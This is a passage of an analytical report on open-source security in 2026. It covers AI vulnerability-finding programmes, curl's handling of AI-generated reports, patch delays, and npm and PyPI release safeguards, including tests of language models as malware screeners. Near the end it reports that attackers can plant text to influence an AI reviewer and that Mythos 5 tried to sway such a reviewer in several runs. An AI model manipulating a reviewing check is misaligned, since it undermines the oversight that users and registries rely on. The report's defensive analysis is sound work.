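Anthropic calls human review the rate-limiting step. Review does limit how fast Anthropic can send reports, but the maintainers' queue is growing even at the current speed. On 22 May the dashboard showed 1,596 reports and 97 patches (quoted in Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). Over the next 164 days the totals rose by 3,491 reports and 532 patches, or about 21 reports and three patches a day. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need nearly four years to deal with the reports they already have.

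This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because Anthropic can miss fixes that maintainers don't announce, and many of the reports are recent. But maintainers would have to patch more than six times as many flaws as Anthropic counted to keep pace with new reports.

The time needed for a single patch is harder to establish. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), gives an average of two weeks for high- or critical-severity flaws. By then, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 such flaws reported to them, so the average presumably reflects the fastest cases. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

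Paid staff fix their own code much faster. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a scanning tool that Anthropic sells to companies, customers used a less capable model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes the speed to companies fixing their own software, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a private reporting process. Patching seems to be limited by the time of people who know the code and have the right to change it.

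Anthropic's funding consists mostly of credits for using its models. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a $35 million fund of these credits, compared with $4 million in direct donations to open-source security organisations. Credits can help a maintainer write and test patches, but they don't pay for the hours spent deciding whether to accept those patches.

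### How much the findings are worth

The low number of patches drew criticism early on. In June, Schneier's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) said there was "something fishy about the data" and objected to Anthropic's refusal to release details. Seven months into the programme, VulnCheck published a longer critique, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, had tracked 442 entries attributable to Anthropic in the public CVE catalogue of known flaws, and only two of those flaws had been used in real attacks.

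VulnCheck also counts only 217 fixes, while the dashboard shows 629. Its figure comes from Anthropic's public ledger, where Anthropic lists findings as coded fingerprints and identifies the affected project only after a waiting period. The ledger had 7,349 entries, far fewer than the number of candidates, so the two fix counts measure different things, and 217 is not a reliable count of all the fixes maintainers have made.

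The ledger also contained about 1,650 duplicates, up from two in September. Anthropic marks an entry "duplicate" when it is the same bug as another of its own findings, so the increase isn't a sign, as VulnCheck suggests, that other people are finding the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. VulnCheck's earlier review, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), provides better evidence of that problem by identifying 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

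Garrity also compared severity ratings for the flaws that both Claude and maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that severe. A maintainer who relied on Claude's ratings would therefore treat almost every flaw as urgent, including most of those that maintainers rated lower.

Cornelißen (2026) checks VulnCheck's criticism against Anthropic's data in *Glasswing* and points out that outsiders can measure only the programme's open-source work. The public record excludes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own products and quietly patch. Anthropic's May update reported that partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws, but other people made that count separately, so it shouldn't be added to the dashboard's.

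### Google's and OpenAI's systems

Google and OpenAI have also built systems that find flaws and propose patches. In October 2025 Google announced CodeMender, an agent that writes a fix and checks that it solves the problem without breaking anything else. In its first six months it contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, and a person reviewed each one before Google submitted it. OpenAI's Aardvark, announced the same month, reads a whole project to work out what an attacker might want from it, examines each new change, and tries to trigger any suspected flaw in an isolated environment. It then suggests a patch for a person to approve. In OpenAI's own tests it identified 92% of known and planted flaws.

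These figures measure different things, so they don't show which company's system is best. The 72 were fixes that Google had contributed, Aardvark's 92% came from a test with known answers, and most of Glasswing's 37,966 are suspected flaws that no one has checked.

A vendor can also do the repair work. Poireault (2026), in *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*, reports that Red Hat, an IBM subsidiary, has fixed 400 flaws through Lightwell, whose clearinghouse is open to all Red Hat customers. This adds paid labour to the repair stage, where it is scarce. Other users of the same packages benefit only if the fixes also reach the original projects.

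### curl's two years of AI reports

The project behind curl, a data-transfer tool, publishes nearly everything about its security reports, so it is the best-documented case of how AI auditing affects maintainers. In April 2019 it started a bug bounty, which pays rewards for reported flaws. By early 2026 the project had confirmed 87 vulnerabilities through the bounty and paid over $100,000 in rewards.

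AI-written reports then made the programme unworkable. In earlier years more than 15% of reports had identified real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 fewer than 5% did, according to *The pressure* and earlier posts by Stenberg, curl's lead developer. Many reports described flaws that didn't exist, and some took a long time to disprove. Stenberg tried several remedies, according to LWN, a news site for Linux developers. He asked people to declare their use of AI, but they soon stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts. Public shaming helped a little. At the end of January 2026 curl stopped paying for reports.

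The bad reports practically disappeared that spring, and a larger number of good ones replaced them. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April, reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and 15–16% were real vulnerabilities. Because the confirmation rate had also more than tripled, there were over six times as many vulnerabilities to fix.

Better models probably explain more of the improvement than the end of the bounty does, since developers from more than 25 other projects, including the Linux kernel, Python and Firefox, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they were seeing the same trend. Ending the bounty may still have driven away people who were only after money. For curl, the complaint that AI floods maintainers with nonsense was accurate in 2025 but is now out of date.

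The accurate reports were harder to handle because nobody could dismiss them. By late spring, curl was getting more than one a day. Stenberg, who normally worked about 50 hours a week, was working more than ever and spending almost all his time on the reports. His wife told him for the first time that she was worried about his hours. In June the project published a record 18 vulnerabilities in one release, according to his newsletter of 26 June (Stenberg, 2026).

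Curl's maintainers refused all vulnerability reports during July. Stenberg (2026) calls this possibly the project's best decision in a long while, in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* and other posts from that period. The maintainers reviewed waiting contributions, improved the documentation and took holidays. They knew of no emergency that followed. They kept supporting paying customers, but the pause did not prompt any company to sign up for a support contract.

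Since 26 October, curl has handled low- and medium-severity flaws in public and kept only high and critical ones private. Anyone can now help assess these public reports or improve a fix. Attackers can read the reports too, and Stenberg accepts that they will have slightly longer to exploit minor flaws. He describes the change as part of a survival strategy for an overloaded team.

### Two results from one scanner

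In October Anthropic began offering open-source projects OSS Scanner, a free service that sends them AI-generated reports without human review. By then Anthropic had found over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities but had checked only about 6,000, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The service removes Anthropic's queue by passing the checking to maintainers who have agreed to do it.

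curl's experience with this scanner includes both its most serious flaw in years and a pile of trivia. An Anthropic researcher used the tool to find a high-severity flaw, curl's first since 2023, as Stenberg reports. The team brought its next release forward by a few weeks and published the fix on 14 October, along with 21 less serious ones. He thinks a successful attack would have been very difficult, but this was still exactly the kind of flaw that a widely used package needs someone to find.

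After curl enrolled, the scanner sent it 45 supposed vulnerabilities in a single email on 5 November. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The scanner found something that needed fixing in 41 of the 45 cases, or 91%, but only 11% of the 45 were vulnerabilities by curl's standards, which the team had recently made stricter. The rate depends on what is counted, which is a good reason to be careful with Glasswing's 94.2% confirmation rate. That figure comes from outside firms and includes flaws that maintainers may never consider worth fixing.

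Many of the reports in the batch also included a suggested patch. A few patches were almost exactly what curl needed, but more often a person had to work through an overlong explanation and write the fix. Following the advice in the completely wrong report would have replaced correct code with code that had the vulnerability the report described. Accepting AI patches automatically would therefore be risky, even for a project as well tested as curl.

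Anthropic had rated 44 of the 45 findings as low severity, so the team could have left most of them for later. Stenberg wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

### Whether anyone answers

curl has a full-time lead developer and a security team. Most other widely used packages have far fewer people, and some have nobody. Someone who finds a flaw but can't reach a maintainer has to choose between staying silent and publishing the flaw without a fix.

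Glasswing offers some of the best large-scale evidence on how often maintainers reply to vulnerability reports. By November, they had answered 3,635 of 5,087 reports (71%). The remaining 29% doesn't measure how many maintainers are unreachable, because one maintainer can leave dozens of reports unanswered, some reports were new, and a few people may fix a flaw without replying. Maintainers can also ignore reports deliberately, as Stenberg did with one emailed to him in July. Anthropic chose important projects and took maintainers' workload into account when contacting them, so finders would probably get a lower reply rate for obscure packages.

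Even an active project can struggle to provide a good private channel. When curl moved its reports to GitHub in February, it found that GitHub emailed the full text of each confidential report to the team, and the team couldn't turn this off. A month later, curl returned to its old platform, HackerOne.

OSS Scanner doesn't solve the contact problem, because maintainers have to sign up. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) says the service is for established, critical projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. This restriction is sensible, since unreviewed findings would only add to an overloaded maintainer's backlog, but it excludes packages whose only maintainer is exhausted or gone. Those packages need somebody to take over before another audit will help them much.

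The usual industry rule is to publish a flaw 90 days after its discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner. This gives a slow maintainer a reason to act, but if a package has no maintainer, the deadline's only effect is that users and attackers learn about the flaw on the same day.

### From a release to an installed fix

A finished patch can wait weeks for a release. curl merges fixes for minor flaws as soon as they work, but most users get them only with the next version. The release cycle that ended with version 8.22.0, at the start of September, lasted 70 days.

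The fix then has to travel through the dependency tree. Suppose an application uses package A, which uses B, which uses a flawed package C, and each requires one exact version of the next. After C's maintainer publishes a fix, B's maintainer has to adopt it and make a release, then A's maintainer has to do the same, and then the application's developers have to update and redeploy. If each of these three steps takes two weeks, the application remains exposed for six weeks after the fix is published. An unresponsive maintainer of A or B can delay it much longer, unless the application's developers override the version of C themselves.

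Log4Shell, a flaw in the Java logging package Log4j, is the best-known example. It became public on 9 December 2021 and was easy to exploit. Log4j's volunteer maintainers released a first fix by the next day but had to correct it several times. Google's analysts then counted over 17,000 packages on Maven Central, about 4% of the registry, that depended on the flawed component. By 19 December, only a quarter of them had a fixed version. An earlier, broader count by the analysts found the flaw more than one level down the dependency chain for over 80% of affected packages, and most often five levels down. Java packages commonly require exact versions of their dependencies, so maintainers at each level usually had to update their requirements.

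That response was unusually quick, with the whole industry paying attention. Google found that fewer than half of the Java packages affected by earlier critical flaws had ever been fixed. In July 2022 the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, predicted that vulnerable copies of Log4j would remain in use for a decade or longer. By then, one federal department had spent 33,000 hours on its response.

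The security company Veracode examined about 38,000 applications in late 2023 and found that 2.8% still ran versions of Log4j vulnerable to Log4Shell. Another 32% used a much older version that had other serious flaws and no longer received fixes. Most organisations had evidently fixed Log4Shell, but many did not update their software routinely.

Some copies of a package can't be updated through any registry. A large US power infrastructure company asked curl's maintainers to update an old copy of curl's library on its Windows machines after a scanner flagged it as vulnerable. The maintainers couldn't, because another application had installed the file and only that application's maker knew how it had been built. Stenberg suggested that the company find out which program was using it. More AI auditing increases the number of known flaws in such files but doesn't make the files easier to replace.

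### How quickly attacks follow a patch

The time available for all this began shrinking before AI could write good exploits. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, found that for flaws attackers exploited after a patch existed, the average time between the patch and the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018–2019 to five days in 2023. Those figures leave out the many flaws that nobody ever exploits.

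AI seems likely to shorten the time further. As described earlier, Mythos Preview turned public records of known Linux flaws into a working exploit in less than a day, and Google has found attackers using agents to compare code before and after a patch. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that agents can also use clues that appear before the official announcement. Open-source projects often fix code in public, so an innocent-looking change may reveal a flaw that the people involved are still keeping secret. Madhavapeddy wants projects to patch and release faster because secrecy now protects them less.

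curl has seen a harmless version of this. Stenberg writes that as soon as the project announces vulnerabilities and their fixes, many researchers give them to AI models to look for similar mistakes or gaps in the fix. Attackers can do the same, and they don't report what they find.

But only two of the 442 flaws that VulnCheck tracked had been exploited by November. Either attackers have little use for most AI-found flaws or they haven't got round to them yet, and seven months is too short to tell which. For now, the evidence supports installing fixes for serious, reachable flaws within days and handling the rest through routine updates. Treating every flaw as an emergency would overwhelm users, as the reports overwhelmed curl's maintainers.

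### Proving that a kind of flaw is absent

An audit can find flaws but can't show that none are left. Formal verification can rule out a precisely stated kind of flaw. The programmer, or now an AI model, writes down a property the code should have and a mathematical proof that it does, and a small trusted program checks every step of the proof.

A function might copy items into a space with room for ten. Tests might use only three or seven items and find no problem. A proof has to cover every number of items the function could receive, so it can't succeed until the code rejects an eleventh.

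Proofs of this kind used to take too much work for nearly all software. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). For some libraries, it first had to fix bugs that made the property false. Because a machine checks the proofs, nobody has to trust the model that wrote them or read thousands of lines of reasoning. This avoids the review queue that delays Glasswing.

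People still have to check what each proof covers. For a library used with RISC-V chips, Claude proved that certain test programs built from it can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proof doesn't cover larger inputs, parts of the library that the test programs never use, or errors that arise when several tasks run at once.

It also covers only memory errors. Stenberg counted 81 confirmed vulnerabilities in curl in 2026 up to November, and estimates that a memory-safe language would most likely have prevented 14 of them. A complete proof of memory safety would presumably have prevented a similar number, leaving about 67. JavaScript and Python packages, which rarely have memory errors, would benefit even less. They would need proofs that the program does what it is supposed to do, such as enforcing who may read which record. Someone would first have to state those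 rules correctly.

A proof also applies to only one version of the code. curl accepts about 11 changes a day, and any of them could invalidate the proof. If AI can repair proofs as easily as it writes them, a project could check every change before accepting it and keep some new flaws out instead of finding them years later.

None of this would stop a malicious release from an authorised account. The attackers who took over axios left its own code alone and added a dependency, so a proof about that code would still have been valid. Code that steals passwords can also be free of memory errors. Even a proof that a package never sends data to strangers would help only if something compared the published release with the verified source before people installed it.

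## Checks on publishing and installing new releases

A new release can be checked or held back at several points between the maintainer's login and a user's machine. npm and PyPI have tightened many of these checks since the Shai-Hulud worms appeared. Many are still optional, though, and in 2026 attackers got past some of the best ones by making a project's own release system publish for them.

### Stronger logins

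Two-factor authentication stops an attacker who has only a password, so it would probably have prevented the eslint-scope attack. PyPI has required it for every publishing account since January 2024, according to Stéphane Robert's blog. heise online's *After major npm attack* reports that after the first Shai-Hulud wave, GitHub announced the same requirement for people who publish to npm by hand. Some npm tokens can skip the second step until about January 2027.

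A fake login page can collect a one-time code along with the password, and the attacker can use both on the real site within seconds. GitHub plans to replace one-time codes with a standard called FIDO, according to Petri's *GitHub Announces New Security Updates to Block NPM Supply Chain Attacks*. With FIDO, a phone or security key responds only to the genuine website.

An attacker may also bypass the login through account recovery. Since June 2026, GitHub has put high-impact npm accounts into read-only mode for 72 hours when someone changes the email address or uses a recovery code. This gives the real owner time to notice and object.

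InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) reports that developers disagree about whether a three-day delay is enough. One wanted 30 days because maintainers travel and take holidays. Another suggested measuring how long maintainers take to respond to real compromises and setting the delay slightly longer than that. A third described paying eight dollars for the expired email domain of a package's only author, which would have allowed the developer to reset the author's password and send code to about 70,000 companies. No delay would have helped, because nobody was reading that author's email. Delays depend on a maintainer who is still watching the package, which many packages lack.

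Even the best login wouldn't have stopped the axios attackers, who controlled the lead maintainer's computer.

### Publishing without a stored credential

Trusted publishing removes the long-lived token from the build pipeline, so an attacker who searches a laptop or an old configuration file finds no publishing token. A maintainer tells the registry which repository and which release process may publish the package. When that process runs, the build service confirms its identity to the registry with a signed message, and the registry issues it a short-lived credential.

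PyPI introduced the method in April 2023 and npm followed in July 2025. Both still accept ordinary tokens. New npm tokens with publishing rights expire after at most 90 days, according to the OpenJS Foundation, which supports many JavaScript projects.

Trusted publishing doesn't close the other ways to publish a package. npm recommends that maintainers also forbid tokens, but they have to choose that setting themselves, and even then, a person with two-factor authentication can publish by hand. A package can have up to ten trusted configurations, and a release needs to match only one, so a forgotten configuration for an old test version is as useful to an attacker as the main one. npm supports trusted publishing from only three cloud build services, so maintainers who use their own machines still rely on tokens.

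The registry also has to identify the trusted repository correctly. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) reports that npm tied trust to a repository's name instead of its permanent identity, a flaw the security company Bloom Security found in 2026. If a project gave up its name, a stranger could claim the name and inherit the trust. npm had made a similar mistake in 2018, when it briefly let other people take the names of packages it had accidentally deleted.

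The flaw affected more than 1,500 packages, but they had only about 10 million all-time downloads combined, or fewer than 7,000 each on average. GitHub released a fix on 2 October, almost four months after Bloom reported the problem. A new configuration now expires unless the project publishes with it within two days, and the first successful release ties the configuration to the repository's permanent identity.

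The more general weakness remains. Whoever can start or change the trusted release process can publish, even without ever holding a credential.

### A person who approves each release

npm's staged publishing, which became generally available in May 2026, puts a person between the pipeline and the public. The pipeline uploads the finished package to a queue, and nobody can install it until a maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication. The temporary credential that uploads the package can't approve it. An attacker who takes over the pipeline therefore still needs the maintainer's second factor.

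An attack like LiteLLM's October compromise would have been harder on npm. In that attack, two engineers' tokens taken in the same intrusion were enough to start and approve a release. Under npm's rules, an attacker could not have given the final approval with a token taken from an automated system.

npm requires the approver to be a maintainer but doesn't require a second person. That makes staged publishing practical for the many packages with only one publisher. It also means that one maintainer's computer may be enough to defeat it, if the attacker can use the second factor from there. A maintainer who has gone bad can simply approve his own release, as the attackers behind event-stream and xz could have done.

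Approvers also need to inspect what they are approving. npm lets maintainers download and inspect a staged package, but it is introducing a way to approve up to 100 packages with one two-factor check. A company that releases dozens of linked packages together needs something like this, but anyone approving that many at once is unlikely to read them all first.

InfoQ pointed out in August that the moderate changes were automatic, while staged and trusted publishing were optional. GitHub has since partly addressed this. New trusted publishing configurations can only stage releases unless a maintainer also allows direct publishing, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026). Older configurations work as before, so projects that set up trusted publishing early may now have the weaker version.

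### Valid provenance on malicious releases

A provenance attestation is a signed record of which source code and build system produced a release. npm creates one automatically when a public project publishes a public package through trusted publishing on GitHub or GitLab. PyPI has supported signed attestations since November 2024.

The record can expose a release that did not come from the project's pipeline. The attackers who took over axios published by hand, and those who first compromised LiteLLM uploaded their versions straight to PyPI. If a project normally supplies attestations, users can reject a release that lacks one. Someone has to check for the attestation, and The Hacker News' *GitHub Launches npm Firewall to Block Malicious Packages Before Installation* (2026) reports that GitHub's new package firewall for npm can do this for an organisation.

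The attack on OpenAPI React Query Codegen shows the limit of this protection. The package, which writes code for connecting a website to an online service, has about 150,000 downloads a week. On 28 August 2026 an attacker published ten malicious versions in 21 minutes, all with valid provenance, according to Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026).

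Sharma (2026), in *@7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Compromised Through an Exposed npm Publishing Workflow*, explains that an outsider exploited the project's own release process. *Mini Shai-Hulud hits openapi-react-query-codegen*, by the security company Mend, adds that the attacker did this without stealing an npm token or hijacking a maintainer's account. The project's build system produced the malicious versions, so npm accepted them and their attestations were accurate.

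Wiz (2026) reports that the versions were available for about three hours. It counts eight versions rather than ten, probably because two didn't carry the same malware. If the package's downloads were spread evenly over the week, about 2,700 would fall in those three hours, although not all of them would have fetched a malicious version.

A similar attack had hit Red Hat in June. Someone took over an employee's GitHub account and used it to publish malicious versions of more than 30 packages through the company's pipeline. The attacker worked outside the main branch, so the rules protecting that branch did not apply. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* notes that every trust check along the way passed. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, writes, "The certificate was accurate, the packages really were built by that pipeline."

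An attestation is therefore evidence of where a package came from, but not that the code is safe or that anyone meant to release it. A registry could require more than a valid signature, such as proof that the code came from a branch where changes need review. That might have stopped the Red Hat releases, but the registry would still accept malicious code that a trusted maintainer had put on that branch, as Jia Tan could have done at xz.

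Some developers want npm to let authors sign packages themselves, as Linux distributions have done since the 1990s. If the signing key had been kept away from the pipeline, the malicious packages in both the August and June attacks would have lacked a signature. But one commenter quoted by InfoQ pointed out that a pipeline that holds the key will sign malicious packages too. He thinks Linux distributions are safe mainly because few people can release updates and there is a delay before users get them.

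### Screening at the registry

A registry can also check the code itself. In July 2026 npm announced that it would scan each new release before anyone can install it. GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026) says the scan usually takes about five minutes, after which npm publishes the release, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. Publishers can appeal a block. Maintainers can't approve a staged release until its scan has finished.

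Before publication is the right time to scan a release, because a malicious version that never becomes available harms nobody, but how much npm's scan catches is unknown. OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* points out that npm was already scanning every version in April, before the Mini Shai-Hulud attack got through, and that GitHub has published neither a catch rate nor a false-alarm rate. It expects quick scans to catch familiar malware but miss harmful code that arrives in a later version or acts only under certain conditions, both of which the event-stream attacker relied on.

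OpenSourceMalware also thinks the five-minute scan contradicts GitHub's statement in April that a person confirms each detection before npm acts. The two are compatible if harmless packages pass in five minutes and suspicious ones wait for a reviewer. But GitHub hasn't said how often npm now blocks a package automatically.

Legitimate security tools can look a lot like malware, so npm asks their maintainers to declare what each package does and to publish it with two-factor authentication. The declaration helps reduce false alarms, but it does little to identify malware because attackers won't fill it in.

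### How well AI screens packages

AI models can read unfamiliar code and explain what it seems to do, which makes them an obvious choice for this job. Ryan, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages*, tested 13 models. They scored the models with F1, a number from 0 to 1 that combines precision, the share of alerts that are real, with recall, the share of malicious packages that a model catches:

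F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

The average scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.99. The models caught most of the malicious packages but often flagged safe ones. They were worse at explaining their verdicts, scoring 0.69 on a separate task for naming the general type of harmful behaviour and 0.48 for identifying its specific signs in the code. Ryan and colleagues recommend using models to pick out suspicious packages for people to review.

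The range of scores is more informative than the best score. The researchers collected 4,070 packages, but the detection test used one file from each of only 103 packages, 10 of them malicious, so each malicious package counted for ten percentage points of recall in a single run. The harmless packages had at most 260 lines of code, and the models did worse on longer packages in the explanation task. Most of the 13 models were small, and the only proprietary one, GPT-4.1, dates from April 2025. Today's best models would presumably do better, but we can't tell from this test by how much.

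An AI reviewer that scores well on such a test can also raise many false alarms in practice. Suppose a registry receives 10,000 releases, of which 5 are malicious. The reviewer detects 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. On average, the results are as follows.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 4.75 | 0.25 | 5 |
| Harmless | 99.95 | 9,895.05 | 9,995 |
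| All releases | 104.7 | 9,895.3 | 10,000 |

The reviewer raises about 105 alerts, of which fewer than 5 are real. Its F1 on the 10,000 releases would be about 0.09. The same reviewer would score about 0.93 on a test set like the one Ryan and colleagues used, with 10 malicious packages and 93 harmless ones. The scores differ because the 10,000 releases include about 2,000 harmless ones for every malicious one, while the test set has about nine. For half of its alerts to be real, the reviewer could wrongly flag only about one in 2,100 harmless releases.

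npm's overall numbers are less extreme than this invented case. GitHub wrote in April that npm receives over 30,000 packages a day and that hundreds of them are malicious. If 300 are, the same reviewer would raise roughly 580 alerts a day and about half would be real. OpenSourceMalware cites a much lower count of around 46 malicious packages a day earlier in the year, which would make only about one alert in eight real. Many of these are presumably new packages that nobody relies on. Malicious updates to established packages are far rarer, so screening for them probably looks more like the invented case.

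A second check helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If a second reviewer with the same error rates but independent errors examined the 105 alerts, about 4.5 real alerts and one false one would remain. But two similar AI models tend to misjudge the same packages, so a person or a different kind of tool makes a better second reviewer.

An attacker can also put text in a package to influence an AI reviewer. Mythos 5 tried to sway such a reviewer in several of its runs in July. An AI reviewer's approval therefore shouldn't be enough to release a package, and the reviewer shouldn't be able to publish anything itself.

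### Waiting before installing

Users can wait before installing a new release. Since April 2026, pnpm, an alternative to npm's package manager, has by default refused to install versions less than 24 hours old. npm has offered a similar setting since February but leaves it off by default. Robert considers this close to not having the setting at all, because most projects never change the default. Since July, Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, has waited three days before proposing a new release.

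Waiting 24 hours before installing a new release would have protected users from the malicious versions of eslint-scope, axios, LiteLLM and OpenAPI React Query Codegen, which were all removed within hours. Even a week's wait would not have stopped the harmful versions of event-stream and xz, which were available for more than a month.

A wait gives other people time to find the harm, so its value depends on how quickly they do. If a malicious release has the same chance of discovery in every hour and takes d hours to discover on average, the share of such releases that outlast a wait of w hours is

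e^(−w ÷ d).

If it takes an average of 10 hours to catch a malicious release, about 9% of them get past a one-day wait and fewer than 0.1% get past a three-day wait. If the average is 50 days, 87% get past a one-week wait.

If everybody waits, discovery may also take longer. A user reported the eslint-scope attack, and researchers found the first LiteLLM malware after it crashed one of their machines. Neither discovery would have happened during the wait if no one had installed the package. Security companies and registry scanners examine releases immediately, so the delay still gives them time to find malware. Attackers can also write code that does nothing until the usual wait is over. Waiting periods are thus a good defence against the fast takeovers that make up most known cases, but they depend on scanning that can detect malware before it harms a user.

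Waiting periods also delay fixes, and attackers who exploit a newly patched flaw now tend to start within days. A seven-day wait for every update would leave many users exposed when those attacks began. The delays can also add up if packages require exact versions, because the maintainer at each level may wait before passing on the update.

Dependabot avoids much of this problem by proposing security updates immediately. But an attacker with a maintainer's account can call a malicious release an urgent fix, so it is safer for someone other than the publisher to decide which releases qualify for such an exception. Permanent exceptions for particular packages are worse, because they leave every release of those packages unprotected, which an attacker might exploit.

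### Why pinning can backfire

Pinning a dependency to an exact version delays new releases until someone asks for them, but it protects users only if the old version's contents stay the same. On PyPI, a publisher could add new files to an old release, and some users who had pinned that release might then have received them. Since 22 July 2026, PyPI has refused new files once a release is 14 days old, according to Stéphane Robert's blog. PyPI estimated that this would inconvenience 56 of the 15,000 most downloaded projects.

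A larger problem is that a project can pin only its direct dependencies in its manifest. In a study of npm, He and colleagues tested what pinning them achieves. They took 10,000 packages and 10,000 other software projects and made a copy of each manifest with every direct dependency pinned. Then they worked out what npm would have installed from the original and the pinned copy at five dates over a year. To measure exposure to malicious updates, they counted every dependency in each resulting tree that still accepted a range of versions.

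On average, pinning reduced that number from 432 to 428, or about 1%. The effect depended on the size of the tree. In their statistical model, pinning multiplies the number of open ranges by roughly

0.595 × N^0.084,

where N is the number of direct and indirect dependencies. A project with 50 dependencies gets about 17% fewer ranges. One with 2,000 gets about 13% more. He and colleagues put the crossover at 498 dependencies, and 26% of the software projects in their sample had at least that many.

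Pinning can add open ranges to a dependency tree because npm can install several versions of the same package. Suppose an application uses packages P and Q, and Q uses P. The application accepts any version of P from 1.2 up to 2.0, while Q needs at least 1.5. npm can install one recent copy of P that satisfies both. If P has three dependencies, all with ranges, the tree contains six open ranges: the application's two, Q's one and P's three.

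Now the application pins Q and version 1.2 of P. That version is too old for Q, so npm installs a second, newer copy of P. Pinning removes the application's two ranges, but Q's range remains and each copy of P adds three more, for a total of seven ranges. The old copy may also rely on packages that newer versions of P have dropped. In a large tree, such duplication happens often enough to outweigh the benefit of pinning.

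The count somewhat overstates the danger, because an attacker gains little from the second range if both copies of P accept the same malicious release of one of their dependencies. He and colleagues also count opportunities for attack, not actual attacks. Still, the result is strong evidence that pinning direct dependencies gives large npm projects very little protection. Pinning also raised the average number of dependencies with known flaws from 2.1 to 2.7, though the study assumed that developers never updated their pins during the year, and a team that updated them would do better. Results may differ for package managers that allow only one version of each package.

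Applications can avoid the problem with a lockfile, but packages cannot. Only 44% of the software projects in the sample had one in their repository.

### What 100 careful packages could do

He and colleagues then asked whether a few well-placed packages could protect everyone else. They simulated attacks on a map of about 1.57 million npm packages and 7.9 million dependencies. For each possible target, they calculated the share of all npm downloads that went to packages the attack could reach. A successful attack on one of the 1,000 targets with the greatest impact would affect an average of 1.93% of downloads.

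In the simulation, the maintainers of selected packages pin their dependencies, review every update and accept only the harmless ones. Of the several ways tested for selecting these packages, the best was to multiply a package's downloads by the number of dependency paths that run through it, because such a package lies between many possible targets and many users. The table shows how far the average impact fell.

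| Packages defended | Pinning direct dependencies | Passing pinned versions downstream |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.2% | 51.3% |
| 100 | 30.1% | 75.8% |

With 100 packages, ordinary pinning would cut the average share of affected downloads from 1.93% to about 1.35%. The second method, which He and colleagues call transitive pinning, would cut it to about 0.47%. npm doesn't offer this. To do so, it would have to let developers publish a package with the exact versions of all its direct and indirect dependencies, then install those versions when other people install the package.

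Suppose a web framework uses a logging package, which uses a package for colouring text, and an attacker publishes a malicious version of the colouring package. If the framework has pinned only the logging package, npm still looks up the newest allowed version of the colouring package and installs the malicious one. If the framework could pass on its whole list of pinned versions, npm would keep the old version for everyone who gets the colouring package through the framework, until the framework's maintainers had reviewed the new one.

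The reductions come from review as much as from pinning. The simulation assumes that the chosen maintainers review every update immediately and never miss a malicious one, which no real team could do. Transitive pinning would also require them to review updates across their entire dependency tree, and many are already overloaded. The study therefore shows how much well-funded reviewers could achieve in the best case.

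It also assumes that malicious packages stay available for a long time, citing an earlier average of 209 days. A short wait would give much of the same protection against a takeover that npm removes within hours, with far less work. Collective review would be most useful against slower attacks like event-stream, if the reviewers could recognise the harmful code. The simulation gave similar results when the attacker chose active projects at random or packages with very few maintainers, so the benefit doesn't depend on attackers choosing the most popular targets.

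### Limits on code that runs during installation

If a malicious release gets through every other check, the package manager can still stop its code from running during installation. *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default* (Gooding, 2026) reports that almost every npm worm and credential thief since late 2025 ran its code at that stage. Version 12 of npm blocks such code unless the project has approved the package. It also blocks an automatic build step that attackers had started using because some scanners checked only for ordinary install scripts. The malicious OpenAPI React Query Codegen versions also ran during installation, so users with the new defaults had some protection that provenance could not give.

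When npm finds an unapproved script, it prints a warning, skips the script and continues. Some legitimate packages fail later because they need the script to compile a component or download a browser. Developers have to approve these packages, and the approval usually covers future versions, so an attacker who compromises an approved package may still be able to run code immediately. The approval tool shows which command a script will run but not what the command does, such as whether it reads private files or contacts a server.

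npm was late to this change. pnpm switched off dependencies' install scripts in January 2025, and Go never ran code from a dependency during installation at all. Installing a Python package from source can still run its code, although most popular packages come in a ready-built form that doesn't. RubyGems remains open to the same kind of attack.

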